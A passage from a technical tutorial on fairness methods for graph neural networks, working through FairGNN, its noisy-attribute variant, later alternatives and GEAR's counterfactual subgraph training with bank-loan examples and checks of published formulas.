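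The adversary and the covariance penalty can therefore cover for each other. An adversary that reads the representations could pick up the difference in spread in the table, which the covariance misses. But a linear adversary mostly compares averages too, so some gaps can get past both terms. Take a one-number representation with w = 1:

| Group | Values of h | Mean h | Mean score | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
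| 0 | 0.1 for 90%, −0.9 for 10% | 0 | 0.501 | 90% |
| 1 | 1 for half, −1 for half | 0 | 0.500 | 50% |

The linear adversary does no better than chance, the covariance is less than 0.001, and Δ_SP is 40 points. Training may not produce this pattern, and FairGNN's gaps on Pokec-z were under two points. But a low covariance and an adversary at chance do not establish parity, so the bank should measure Δ_SP directly. It could also train a stronger classifier to predict s from the frozen representations.

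### The joint objective, and a sign to check

Dai and Wang combine the four losses into one objective:

min over θ_G, θ_E, max over θ_A: L_C + L_E + α L_R − β L_A

Here θ_G, θ_E and θ_A are the weights of the classifier, the estimator and the adversary. The number α sets the strength of the covariance penalty, and β sets the strength of the adversary.

The minus sign before β L_A is wrong under the earlier definition, in which L_A is high when the adversary succeeds. Subtracting it would reward the classifier for revealing s and the adversary for guessing wrongly. The objective works if L_A is instead the adversary's cross-entropy, which is the same quantity with the opposite sign.

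| Adversary's answers | −β L_A, with L_A as defined | −β L_A, with L_A as cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for the right group | +0.21β | −0.21β |
| Always 0.5 | +1.39β | −1.39β |

The classifier minimises this term, so the term should be lower when the adversary guesses than when it succeeds. This is true in the last column, but the reverse is true in the middle column. Dai and Wang print the same formula with the same definition in *Learning Fair Graph Neural Networks with Limited and Private Sensitive Attribute Information*, an extended version of the original paper.

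Anyone implementing the method from the paper should check the sign of the adversarial term. A few updates of the adversary with the classifier frozen should improve the adversary's predictions of s, and a few updates of the classifier on the adversarial term alone, with the adversary frozen, should make them worse.

### The training loop

Dai and Wang's training algorithm has a pretraining stage followed by a loop. Adversarial methods usually update the two opponents in turn, which gives these steps:

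1. Pretrain the estimator on the nodes with known s, using L_E alone.
2. Estimate s for all the other nodes.
3. Hold the adversary fixed and update the classifier and the estimator to lower the joint objective.
4. Hold the classifier fixed and update the adversary to predict ŝ from the new representations.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training converges.

The sensitive-attribute estimator needs pretraining because the fairness terms are useless while its estimates ŝ are random. If ŝ is unrelated to the true attribute s, removing information about ŝ from the node representations does not remove information about s.

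To stabilise the adversarial training, Dai and Wang train the adversary on soft labels, which are the estimator's probabilities instead of a hard 0 or 1. Suppose the estimator gives a client a 0.7 probability of being in group 1. With a hard label, the target is 1, and the adversary's loss keeps falling as its prediction approaches 1. With the soft label, the loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the adversary predicts 0.7, and rises to 1.39 when it predicts 0.99. A hard label also jumps from 0 to 1 when the estimate moves from 0.49 to 0.51, while the soft label changes by only 0.02.

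The adversary's loss is worth watching during training, but its chance level depends on the group sizes and is not always 0.69. On Pokec-z, about 35% of users belong to the smaller region, so an adversary that predicts a 35% probability of that region for every user has an average cross-entropy of about 0.65 over all nodes. If the loss settles near that level, this particular adversary has learned nothing useful for predicting region. Large swings above that level and back suggest the circular pattern described earlier.

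Dai and Wang's public code trains FairGCN on Pokec-z for 2,000 epochs, or passes over the training data. Among the epochs with validation accuracy above 0.69 and AUC above 0.76, it reports the one with the smallest sum of Δ_SP and Δ_EO. This selection requires the true s of the validation nodes, so the full procedure uses more than the 200 known values that the estimator trains on. The code needs version 0.4.3 of the Deep Graph Library, and according to the README, other versions can change the results a lot. The PyG-Debias package has a newer implementation.

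### Keeping the estimator out of the fairness losses

A second problem is that training minimises the joint objective over the estimator's weights as well as the classifier's. The fairness terms depend on ŝ, so training can reduce them by changing the estimates of s instead of making the predictions fairer.

Suppose four clients have scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, and the estimator gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 of being in group 1. The covariance is 0.12. If the estimator moves all four probabilities to 0.5, the covariance falls to zero, although the scores have not changed. The adversarial term can also improve when only the estimates change. If the adversary predicts 0.9 for a client and the estimate moves from 0.8 to 0.2, the adversary's cross-entropy rises from 0.54 to 1.86, making it appear that the classifier has hidden s.

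The loss L_E discourages such changes, but it is computed only on nodes with known s. On Pokec-z, this excludes 67,597 users. The estimator uses the same weights for everyone, which limits how far these users' estimates can drift but doesn't prevent drift entirely.

The remedy is to treat ŝ as a constant in the covariance penalty and the adversarial term, so that only L_E updates the estimator. In PyTorch, which the public code uses, this means detaching ŝ before it enters those terms. Freezing the estimator after pretraining also keeps those terms from changing it. The README doesn't specify whether the code does either, or which sign it gives the adversarial term, so both are worth checking in the training script. One test is to hold out some nodes with known s and track the estimator's AUC on them. If the AUC falls while the fairness terms improve, the estimator is probably changing its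 predictions to lower the penalty.

### Choosing the weights

The symbols α and β change meaning partway through the paper. In the objective, α multiplies the covariance penalty and β the adversarial term. In the study of how the weights affect results, Dai and Wang describe α as controlling the adversary and β as controlling the covariance penalty. The FairGAT settings confirm the swap: the main experiments use α = 2 and β = 0.1, and a later experiment on the same model uses α = 0.1 and β = 2. The extended version of the paper has the same inconsistency. In the notation of the objective, the settings are:

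| | Covariance weight (α) | Adversary weight (β) |
|---|---|---|
| FairGCN, main experiments | 100 | 1 |
| FairGAT, main experiments | 2 | 0.1 |
| Range recommended for FairGAT on Pokec-z | 5 to 20 | 0.001 to 0.01 |

The public command for FairGCN on Pokec-z also sets alpha to 100 and beta to 1. Using the recommended ranges directly in the objective would give a covariance weight of at most 0.01 and an adversary weight of at least 5. On Pokec-z, a gap of 0.10 in mean score would add only about 0.0002 to the loss, so the covariance penalty would have almost no effect and the adversary would dominate.

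With FairGCN's covariance weight of 100, a gap of 0.10 in mean score on Pokec-z adds about 2.3 to the loss, over three times the 0.69 that the classifier would lose by giving everyone a score of 0.5. With FairGAT's weight of 2, the same gap adds about 0.05. Training therefore pushes FairGCN strongly to close the gap before improving accuracy any further, and pushes FairGAT much less.

Dai and Wang tested FairGAT on Pokec-z with adversary weights from 0.0001 to 1 and covariance weights from 1 to 100. Classification performance hardly changed as long as the adversary weight was at most 0.01 and the covariance weight at most 20, but it fell quickly beyond those values. Δ_SP fell steadily as the covariance weight rose. As the adversary weight rose, Δ_SP fell at first but then went up again, which Dai and Wang attribute to the difficulty of optimising the classifier when the adversary's influence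 is very large.

The recommended ranges exclude the settings from the main experiments. FairGAT's covariance weight of 2 is below the range and its adversary weight of 0.1 is ten times the upper limit, yet its accuracy was within half a point of a plain GAT's. FairGCN's weights are the largest values in both grids. The best weights probably depend on each other and on the type of GNN, so the ranges are only a starting point for a search. A bank should search again on its own data and extend the grid if the best setting lies at the edge, as it did for FairGCN.

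### What each part contributes

Dai and Wang removed or weakened one part of FairGNN at a time on Pokec-z, searched again for the best weights, and averaged Δ_SP over five runs:

| Version | Δ_SP |
|---|---|
| No estimator, only the 200 known values of s | Much larger than full FairGNN's |
| MLP as estimator instead of a GCN | Slightly larger |
| No adversary | Much larger than full FairGNN's, but much smaller than a plain GNN's |
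| No covariance penalty | Much larger than full FairGNN's, but much smaller than a plain GNN's |

The estimator mattered because 200 nodes give the adversary too few examples to learn from. Raising the estimator's AUC from 0.69 to 0.80 helped only a little, which suggests that the estimates need to be informative but don't need to be very accurate, at least on Pokec-z.

Each fairness term helped without the other, and the two together did better than either alone. A possible reason, based on the earlier arithmetic, is that the covariance penalty equalises mean scores but can leave approval rates unequal, while the adversary can catch other differences but is harder to train. But the ablation does not show that the adversary is irreplaceable. In the weight study, Δ_SP kept falling as the covariance weight rose to 100, the largest value tested, so a version without the adversary might have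 closed more of the gap with a larger weight, at some cost in accuracy. Testing this properly would require comparing the versions at equal accuracy.

Dai and Wang also varied the number of known sensitive attributes from 200 to 3,000. FairGAT's Δ_SP stayed low throughout, while the version without an estimator needed many more than 200 known values to become effective. With more known values, FairGAT classified slightly better and the version without an estimator slightly worse. FairGAT still reduced bias when they raised the number of known labels from 500 to 2,000.

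### When the known attributes are noisy

The original FairGNN assumes that the known values of s are correct. Dai and Wang later adapted it to values with deliberate errors, because people may be more willing to disclose s if nobody can be sure of any one answer. In this version, NT-FairGNN, each user's device flips the true value with probability ρ before sending it. This is a form of local differential privacy, which limits how much a single report can reveal about its sender.

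The device reverses each answer with probability ρ = 1/(e^ε + 1), where ε is the privacy budget. This formula implies that a larger ε gives weaker privacy, although Dai and Wang write that it gives stronger privacy. At ε = 1.39 the device reverses 20% of answers, and at ε = 3 it reverses only about 5%, so each report is more reliable and reveals more.

An estimator trained directly on these reports would learn to predict the noisy value. NT-FairGNN corrects the loss by converting the estimator's prediction into the probability of each possible report. If the estimator gives a user a 0.9 probability of being in group 1 and ρ is 0.2, the probability of a report of 1 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the loss compares 0.74 with the actual report. The adversary and the covariance penalty work as before.

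Dai and Wang gave the model 1,000 noisy values on each Pokec graph and 100 on the NBA graph, and raised ρ from 0 to 40%. FairGCN, which treats the reports as true, became less fair and less accurate as the noise increased. NT-FairGNN also got worse, but its Δ_SP and Δ_EO could still stay below two percentage points. The correction works only if ρ is known and the errors are unrelated to anything else about the person, so it would not fix data in which one group misreports its attribute more often than the other.

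## When FairGNN's guarantee holds

FairGNN's fairness terms compare the estimator's guessed groups, while Δ_SP compares the true groups. Dai and Wang prove that hiding the guessed groups also produces parity between the true groups if two conditions hold, and they expect both to hold in practice. The proof is sound, but one condition is harder to meet than they suggest, and their experiments use a weaker adversary than the proof assumes.

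### From a defeated adversary to parity

Let p₁(h) be the distribution of representations among nodes with ŝ = 1, and p₀(h) the distribution among nodes with ŝ = 0. The proof has four steps.

1. Find the best adversary. For a given h, an answer a contributes p₁(h) log a + p₀(h) log(1 − a) to L_A, which is highest at a = p₁(h) / (p₁(h) + p₀(h)). If a representation is three times as common in estimated group 1 as in estimated group 0, the best answer is 0.75.
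2. Insert that answer into L_A. This gives the expression with the Jensen–Shannon divergence described earlier, so the classifier reaches its optimum only when p₁ and p₀ are identical.
3. Write the estimated groups as mixtures of the true ones. Let π₁ be the share of nodes with ŝ = 1 whose true s is 1, and π₀ the same share among nodes with ŝ = 0. Assume that the estimate and the representation are independent within each true group. Then p₁(h) = π₁ P(h | s = 1) + (1 − π₁) P(h | s = 0), and p₀(h) has the same form with π₀.
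4. Subtract one mixture from the other:

p₁(h) − p₀(h) = (π₁ − π₀) × [P(h | s = 1) − P(h | s = 0)]

At the optimum the left side is zero. If the estimate is informative, meaning π₁ ≠ π₀, the bracket must also be zero. Both true groups then have the same distribution of representations, and since the prediction depends only on h, Δ_SP is zero.

At the exact optimum, any informative estimator is good enough. Training usually stops short of the optimum, and then accuracy matters. The equation also applies to approval rates, so the gap between the true groups is the gap between the estimated groups divided by π₁ − π₀. For two groups of equal size and equal error rates in both:

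| Estimator's accuracy | π₁ − π₀ | True gap if the estimated gap is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9 | 1.1 points |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.7 points |
| 60% | 0.2 | 5 points |
| 55% | 0.1 | 10 points |

This fits the ablation on Pokec-z, in which a weaker estimator left a slightly larger Δ_SP.

Dai and Wang also prove that if the independence condition holds, a classifier that satisfies parity has zero covariance between its scores and ŝ, so the covariance penalty never conflicts with parity. Zero covariance does not guarantee parity, as the earlier example of equal mean scores showed.

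### Separate weights do not make the estimate independent

The independence condition may fail because the estimator and the classifier compute their outputs from the same features and edges. Dai and Wang justify the condition on the grounds that the two models share no parameters, but the two models' outputs can still be related within a true group.

In the earlier graph of six clients, R belongs to group 0 but has one contact in group 1. After one round of averaging, R's value was 5, while the other two members of group 0 had 4. An estimator that averages over the same contacts would also give R a higher probability of belonging to group 1 than the other two. The client with the highest representation in group 0 would then also have the highest estimated probability, which violates the condition.

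A violation can hide a large gap. Take 100 people in each true group and a representation h that is either 0 or 1:

| True group | Estimated group | h = 1 | h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 30 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 50 |

The estimator is informative, since it is right about 80 of the 100 people in each group. In estimated group 1, 50 of the 100 people have h = 1. In estimated group 0, 20 + 30 = 50 of the 100 people do. No adversary can therefore predict the estimated group from h better than chance, and the covariance between h and the estimate is zero. But 70% of true group 1 and 30% of true group 0 have h = 1. If the bank approves everyone with h = 1, Δ_SP is 40 percentage points even though both fairness terms are at their best possible values.

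The proof fails at step 3. Within true group 1, h = 1 for 62.5% of the people the estimator classified correctly and 100% of those it misclassified.

If the two groups are equal in size and the estimator has an error rate of e in each, an estimated gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of up to 2e. That is 40 points for this estimator and 10 points for one that is 95% accurate. Without the independence condition, then, accuracy limits how large a gap can go undetected, whereas the theorem seems to make accuracy almost irrelevant.

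Training can push the classifier towards such an arrangement. If group 1 repays more often, the label loss rewards a representation that carries information about the true group, while the fairness terms penalise only the part of that information that also appears in ŝ. An estimator trained on 200 people will miss some traces of s, such as an employer or hobby that few of them share. The classifier is trained on a different set of people, so it can use those traces without penalty.

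Shared inputs can also cause the opposite error. Suppose half of each true group has h = 1, so parity is exact, but every member of group 0 whom the estimator places in group 1 has h = 1, and every member of group 1 whom it places in group 0 has h = 0. This would happen if both networks treated people who resemble the other group like members of it. With the same 80% accuracy, 70% of estimated group 1 and 30% of estimated group 0 would have h = 1. The covariance would be 0.10, and FairGCN's weight of 100 would turn it into a loss of 10, pushing the classifier away from a solution that was already fair.

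Neither error can have been large in Dai and Wang's experiments. They computed Δ_SP from the test users' true s, and on Pokec-z it was below one point for both FairGCN and FairGAT. This is good evidence that the method works on that graph, but weaker evidence for the theorem, because the public code also uses the validation users' true s to choose which epoch to report.

A bank can check the condition if it knows the true s of some clients whom it did not use to train the estimator. Within each true group, it can compare the approval rates of clients with ŝ = 1 and clients with ŝ = 0. A clear difference means that the condition fails. The bank can also estimate Δ_SP directly from this sample, but the sample has to be fairly large. When approval rates are near 50%, the standard error of the gap is about five percentage points with 200 clients per group and about 1.6 with 2,000.

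### Who discloses the attribute

Dai and Wang chose the users with known s at random. In practice, the people who disclose their group may differ from those who don't. *Fair Graph Machine Learning under Adversarial Missingness Processes* (Lina and Silva, 2023) studies what happens when the pattern of missing values hides bias.

Their example is a small credit network in which some people's gender is unknown. Among people whose gender is known, the parity gap is 0.25. Assigning everyone else the gender of most of their neighbours lowers the gap to 0.09, but another way of filling in the missing genders raises it to 0.47. If the true gap is closer to 0.47, a classifier that looks fair on the imputed data will be far from fair.

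Lina and Silva then tested the effect on real graphs. Finding the most damaging set of values to hide is NP-hard, so they instead hid s for the nodes with the fewest connections, on which GNNs tend to make more mistakes. They trained a GCN to fill in the hidden values, much as FairGNN does, and measured the correlation between the filled-in attribute and the labels. When less than half of the values were known, this consistently understated the true correlation. The largest discrepancy they reported was 433%, on the NBA graph with 20% of the values known. Hiding values at random caused less distortion.

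This pattern can arise unintentionally. For example, a bank's newest clients have few transactions, and therefore few edges, and they may also be the least likely to have filled in an optional form.

### How segregated the graph has to be

The theorem's other condition, an informative estimate, depends on how much the features and edges reveal about s. A high share of intra-group edges does not by itself show that the edges are informative, because a graph with one large group has many such edges even if nodes connect at random. If the smaller group makes up a share p of the nodes, random mixing would give an intra-group share of about p² + (1 − p)².

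The last column of the following table shows where each graph falls between random mixing (0%) and complete segregation (100%). Credit is a graph of credit card holders in which s is age, and Bail is a graph of US defendants in which s is race.

| Graph | Intra-group edges | Expected under random mixing | Distance towards segregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 95% | 54% | 90% |
| NBA | 73% | 61% | 32% |
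| Credit | 88% | 84% | about 25% |
| Bail | 52% | 50% | about 4% |

Most of Credit's 88% share of same-group edges comes from the size of its larger age group, so its similarity to Pokec-z's share is misleading. On Bail, a single neighbour's race barely helps predict a person's race. If each neighbour matched independently with probability 52%, the majority race among 11 neighbours would match the person's only about 55% of the time. An estimator on Bail therefore has to rely on the features, and its AUC of 0.80 on Pokec-z doesn't indicate how well it will perform on Bail.

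The same correction matters for methods that remove edges. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) weakens an edge if it joins two people in the same group and either touches a highly connected node or is part of a triangle. On Credit, 84% of edges would pass the same-group test by chance, so passing it is weak evidence that an edge carries bias. The method also needs s for every node in the graph, so a bank that knows only a few values can't use it.

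Lina and Silva simulated 1,000 nodes in two communities that matched the labels, with s = 1 for 70% of the positive nodes and 30% of the negative ones. Even if every edge had stayed inside its community, only 58% of edges would have joined nodes with the same s, compared with about 50% under random mixing. When the communities were only weakly separated, making the edges uninformative, FairGNN and the other baselines failed to learn even the labels.

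They trace this kind of failure to the estimates ŝ of the sensitive attribute. If ŝ is close to random, the two estimated groups have the same distribution of representations whatever the classifier does, so the adversary cannot guide it towards fairness. The classifier can then assign every node the more common label, which keeps both its label loss and its fairness loss low.

In a segregated graph, the edges make the estimate of the sensitive attribute informative, which helps with one condition, but they also make the estimate unlikely to be independent of h, as the other condition requires. On Pokec-z, the estimator is most likely to misplace users with many friends in the other region, and message passing gives these same users unusual representations in the classifier.

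### What a weak adversary leaves behind

The proof assumes that the adversary can represent any function of h, but Dai and Wang's linear adversary detects only differences between group averages. If it cannot tell the estimated groups apart, this guarantees only that the weighted sum h · w, from which the classifier computes its score, has the same average in both. Under the theorem's two conditions, the averages are also equal in the true groups.

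Approval rates can still differ, as in the earlier example where the bank approved 90% of one group and 50% of the other. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* that the gap in average predicted probability is at most the difference between the predictions at the two group averages, plus a term that grows with the spread of each group around its average. A linear adversary can bring the first term to zero, but its loss does not limit the spread.

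Replacing the linear adversary with a network that has a hidden layer would bring the method closer to the theorem, but a stronger adversary may separate the two estimated groups perfectly. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then at its maximum, log 2, and small changes in the representations do not alter it, so the classifier receives no signal about how to reduce it. (Lina and Silva's appendix gives the divergence as zero in this case, but their conclusion about the missing signal is right.) On a graph as segregated as Pokec-z, this could happen early in training.

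*Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings* (2019) measured how much sensitive information remains after adversarial training by freezing the representations and training a new classifier, a multilayer perceptron, to predict the sensitive attribute from them. On Freebase15k-237, a graph of facts about people and things, the classifier predicted three binary attributes with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 without adversarial training. With it, the AUCs fell to between 0.77 and 0.82, still far above the chance level of 0.5. The information could not be removed completely from this graph's representations without a significant loss of accuracy.

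A new classifier does not always have to be more powerful than the adversary to recover a hidden attribute. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) describes adversarial training of non-graph models that predict people's age. During training, the adversary's predictions became less and less correlated with the attributes the models were supposed to hide. A plain logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered considerable information about those attributes. Logistic regression is as simple as FairGNN's adversary, so the adversary's simplicity cannot fully explain this result. The adversary probably failed to keep up as the representations changed. According to the paper, some information is also hard to remove because the attributes are correlated with the quantity the model has to predict, as region or race may be with repayment.

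Information about s that remains in h does not necessarily widen Δ_SP. FairGNN's last layer uses only the weighted sum h · w, so information about s elsewhere in h does not affect the predictions. It would matter if the bank reused the representations for another decision, such as setting credit limits, because the new model might use that information.

Dai and Wang added the covariance penalty because adversarial training is unstable, and some later results suggest that it remains unstable even with the penalty. When Wang and colleagues ran FairGNN on Pokec-z, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.1 points across runs, compared with 2.4 for an ordinary GCN. A bank that trains FairGNN once could therefore get a model much worse than the published average. It should train the model several times and check each result on clients with known s.

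### Newer methods for missing attributes

Many recent methods keep FairGNN's estimator. *FairGU* (2026), which removes the influence of selected data from a trained GNN, first pretrains a GCN on the nodes with known s and uses its predictions for the other nodes. Other methods handle the estimates differently or don't use them.

Lina and Silva's method, Better Fair than Sorry (BFtS), trains a pessimistic estimator, which predicts the known values of s and fills in the missing ones in whatever way makes the classifier look most biased. The classifier is then trained to be fair under that worst case. In the example of 200 people, this estimator would tend to move the misplaced people back to their true groups, since that would expose the 40-point gap. But the worst case may be far from the truth, and the classifier then gives up accuracy to remove a gap that does not exist. If no values of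 s are known, BFtS uses the labels instead and assumes that the people with worse outcomes belong to the disadvantaged group, which may be wrong for a particular bank.

Wang and colleagues' method, FairGLite, trains an estimator, freezes it, and weights each person in the fairness terms according to the estimator's confidence about them. Freezing prevents training from changing the estimator's predictions to lower the fairness loss. The weights could also help with the counterexample. If the estimator were unsure about exactly the 40 people it got wrong, and they received no weight, 62.5% of the remaining people in estimated group 1 would have h = 1, compared with 37.5% in estimated group 0. The fairness terms would then show a gap of 25 points instead of none. The weights do not help if the estimator is confident in its wrong predictions.

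FairGLite learns a mask that shrinks parts of each representation until the two groups' distributions match under a kernel-based distance, which can detect differences beyond the averages. It also penalises the covariance between s and every component of the representation, and it uses no adversary.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Fair*, use no sensitive attributes. They first train a GNN on the examples it is most confident about, which encourages it to rely on shortcuts. For each training node this GNN misclassifies, they measure how strongly the loss responds to changes in the node's features. They then train a second GNN on all the nodes, giving extra weight to the misclassified nodes whose loss responds most strongly. The idea is that these nodes come disproportionately from the group the model serves badly.

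These are the reported values of Δ_SP for a GCN, FairGNN and each new method, in percentage points:

| Method | Known values of s | Graph | GCN | FairGNN | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFtS | 30% of nodes | Credit | 12.1 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| | | Pokec-n | 11.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| FairGLite | 60% of training and validation nodes | Credit | 11.7 | 12.3 | 3.5 |
| | | Pokec-n | 8.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Grad2Fair | None | Credit | 11.9 | not tested | 4.7 |
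| | | Pokec-n | 2.8 | not tested | 0.9 |

The rows can't be compared with one another because even the ordinary GCN's gap on Pokec-n ranges from 2.8 to 11.1 points. Within each study, the new method had the smaller gap, but BFtS's advantage over FairGNN on these two graphs was at most 0.2 points. It was larger on Bail, where Δ_SP was 19.1 for the GCN, 7.9 for FairGNN and 6.7 for BFtS.

The two results for FairGNN on Credit contradict each other. Lina and Silva found that it halved the gap, while Wang and colleagues found that it slightly widened the gap and cut accuracy from 78.1% to 68.7%. Credit's edges carry little information about age, so a weak estimator of s might explain the poor result. But it is probably not the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues gave FairGNN more known values of s than Lina and Silva did. Differences in tuning or in the training data may matter as much.

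FairGLite's experiments also don't test its main motivation. Wang and colleagues argue that FairGNN works less well when advantaged people disclose their attributes more readily than disadvantaged people, but they hid the attributes of a random 40% of the training and validation nodes.

Grad2Fair's results vary widely between runs. On Credit, the standard deviation of Δ_SP over five runs was 4.6 points, about as large as the average. Zhu and colleagues also left out the first stage of the method on Credit and Pokec-n, because on graphs like Credit the results were both fairer and more accurate without it. Measuring fairness requires the sensitive attribute s, so someone without it could not have made this choice in the same way.

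Tavassoli Kejani, Dornaika and Loubes (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Fairness Regularization for GNNs with Incomplete Sensitive Information*, apply the fairness terms only to labelled people whose s is known. One term penalises the gap in average predicted probability between the groups, and another penalises the same gap among people with a positive label. They report less bias on five datasets with little loss of accuracy. Because the method does not estimate s, it does not need the independence condition or an informative graph. Its weakness is that the labelled sample may be small. With 500 labelled users from Pokec-z, the two groups would have about 176 and 324 members, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about four percentage points in their positive rates. Training could close that gap on the 500 users without closing it for everyone else.

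The choice between these methods may depend on what the bank is allowed to know. According to *fairGNN-WOD*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires creditors to ensure fairness without asking applicants for their race, religion, nationality or sex. A bank under such a rule has no known values of these attributes to train FairGNN's estimator on. *fairGNN-WOD* proposes a method that does not need known values and reports better fairness than existing methods on three graphs, though Zhu and colleagues class it as a method that first predicts the missing attributes. Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues write that European rules on high-risk systems may make it necessary to process sensitive data, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias.

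*FairGE* (2026) argues that FairGNN and similar methods bring back privacy risks by estimating attributes that people deliberately withheld. This objection is strongest on a graph like Pokec-z, where 200 known values are enough to make informative guesses about more than 67,000 other people. A bank that uses an estimator should therefore treat the estimates ŝ as sensitive data and delete them after training, since the finished classifier does not need them to make predictions.

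## Training a classifier with GEAR, step by step

FairGNN can work from a few hundred known sensitive attributes, but GEAR needs s for every node because it changes nodes' sensitive attributes and compares the results. GEAR first extracts a context subgraph for each node, containing the node and its most important neighbours. It then pretrains a variational graph autoencoder, a network that encodes a graph as random latent vectors and reconstructs the graph from them, and uses it to generate versions of each subgraph with changed sensitive attributes. Finally, it trains a GNN to predict the labels while giving every version of a node nearly the same representation.

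As an example, take seven bank clients whose payments form a chain, D–B–A–C–E–F–G. The bank has to decide on a loan for A.

### Choosing the context subgraph

Graph counterfactual fairness considers changes to any node's sensitive attribute s, which would require a causal model of the whole graph. Ma and colleagues avoid modeling the whole graph by assuming that a node depends little on anything outside its context subgraph. This subgraph contains the k most important nodes for each central node, including the node itself. They use k = 20, and the example uses k = 5.

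Personalised PageRank supplies the importance scores. Imagine a random walk that starts at A. At each step it jumps back to A with probability α, and otherwise moves to a random contact of the current client. A client's score is the share of time that the walk spends there. Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, write this as an equation, here with a slightly simpler treatment of the edges:

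π = (1 − α) Ā π + α e_A

The vector π holds the scores, e_A is 1 for client A and 0 for everyone else, and Ā is the table of edges with each column divided by that client's number of contacts. Solving for π gives

π = α (I − (1 − α) Ā)⁻¹ e_A

where I is the identity matrix. Doing this for every starting client gives the score matrix R = α (I − (1 − α) Ā)⁻¹.

Ma and colleagues print R = α (I − (1 − α) Ā), without the inverse. Used as printed, the formula would pick the wrong people. It gives a negative score to every direct contact and zero to everyone else, so the top k would consist of the client and a set of strangers. With α = 0.15, the scores for A are:

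| Client | Steps from A | Score with the inverse | Score as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.315 | 0.150 |
| B | 1 | 0.210 | −0.064 |
| C | 1 | 0.179 | −0.064 |
| E | 2 | 0.106 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0.089 | 0 |
| F | 3 | 0.071 | 0 |
| G | 4 | 0.030 | 0 |

The correct formula selects A, B, C, D and E. The printed formula selects A, D, E, F and G. It leaves out B and C, the only clients A deals with, so A would have no edges in its own subgraph.

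The missing inverse is probably an error carried over from an earlier paper. Of the two works Ma and colleagues cite for this step, *Graph-Bert* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) includes the inverse in the formula, while *Sub-graph Contrast for Scalable Self-Supervised Graph Representation Learning* (Jiao, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) omits it. Both usually set α to 0.15, and Ma and colleagues list no value of their own. Anyone writing the code from Ma and colleagues' paper should restore the inverse and check that a few subgraphs contain the central node's neighbors.

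The selection can also depend on whether the scores come from a row or a column of R. The walk from A gives column A, but Ma and colleagues use row A. In an undirected graph, the row multiplies each score by A's number of contacts and divides it by the other client's number, so it favours clients with few contacts. In the chain, the row and the column select the same five clients. In a payment network, the row would lower the ranking of a large employer or a utility company that deals with thousands of people.

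The inverse takes a lot of memory because it contains a score for every pair of nodes. For the 30,000 people in the Credit graph, that is 900 million numbers, or 3.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. For Pokec-z it is about 18 gigabytes. Klicpera and colleagues ran out of memory with the full matrix on graphs of fewer than 20,000 nodes. They instead start from e_A and apply the first equation repeatedly. Each repetition multiplies the error by at most 0.85, so 30 repetitions leave less than 1% of it. Jiao and colleagues save memory by computing the scores one node at a time. Either way, GEAR does this calculation only once, before training.

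A 20-node subgraph can be too small to hold all of a node's neighbours. Defendants in the Bail graph have 33 neighbours on average, so the average defendant's subgraph leaves out at least 14 of them. People in the Credit graph have only about nine on average, which leaves room for people two steps away.

### Pretraining the autoencoder

GEAR next estimates what a client's savings and contacts would have been if someone's s had been different. Ma and colleagues assume that nothing else in the model causes s, and that s affects the other features, the edges and the labels. They train the autoencoder to approximate these effects from the data rather than writing structural equations for them.

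The encoder and decoder correspond to the steps in the earlier tax example, where Bob's income as an immigrant was calculated from an inferred background variable. The encoder reads a subgraph and infers a latent vector for each node, which should hold whatever s did not cause. The bank then changes s, and the decoder computes new features and edges from the old latent vectors and the new s.

The encoder does not give one fixed vector per node. It gives a mean and a variance for each number in the vector, and training samples from them. With H for the latent vectors, X for the features, A for the edges and S for the sensitive attributes in the subgraph, the reconstruction loss is

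L_r = E[−log p(X, A | H, S)] + KL[q(H | X, A) ‖ p(H)]

The first term is large when the decoder reproduces the subgraph badly. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from a standard normal distribution, p(H). For one latent number with mean m and variance v, it equals ½(m² + v − 1 − ln v). The divergence is 0.14 for a vague encoding with m = 0.5 and v = 0.8, and 2.70 for a sharp one with m = 2 and v = 0.1, so training pushes the encoder to store only what helps the reconstruction.

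Giving S to the decoder separately lets the bank change s while holding H fixed. This works only if H does not contain s, but the encoder can easily put it there because its input features include s. The decoder could then take the group from H and ignore S, so changing s would have no effect and the "counterfactual" would be a copy of the original.

GEAR prevents this with an adversary, which Ma and colleagues call a discriminator. For each subgraph, they average s over all the nodes, including the central one, and sort the averages into B = 4 ranges. In the example, A, B and D are in group 1 and C and E are in group 0, so the average is 0.6, which falls in the range from 0.5 to 0.75 if the ranges have equal width. The discriminator D reads H and predicts the range. Its term and the full pretraining loss are

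L_d = Σ_b E[log D(H, b)]

L_a = L_r + β L_d, with β = 10

D(H, b) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to range b. Training alternates between updating the encoder and decoder to lower L_a, with the discriminator fixed, and updating the discriminator to raise L_a, with everything else fixed. The sign is correct in this loss, unlike in FairGNN's printed objective. L_d is high when the discriminator succeeds, so the encoder lowers the loss by hiding the average.

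In the code for the sum over ranges, the average for range b should cover only the subgraphs whose true range is b. If it covered all subgraphs, the discriminator would do best by giving every range the same probability, whatever H contains.

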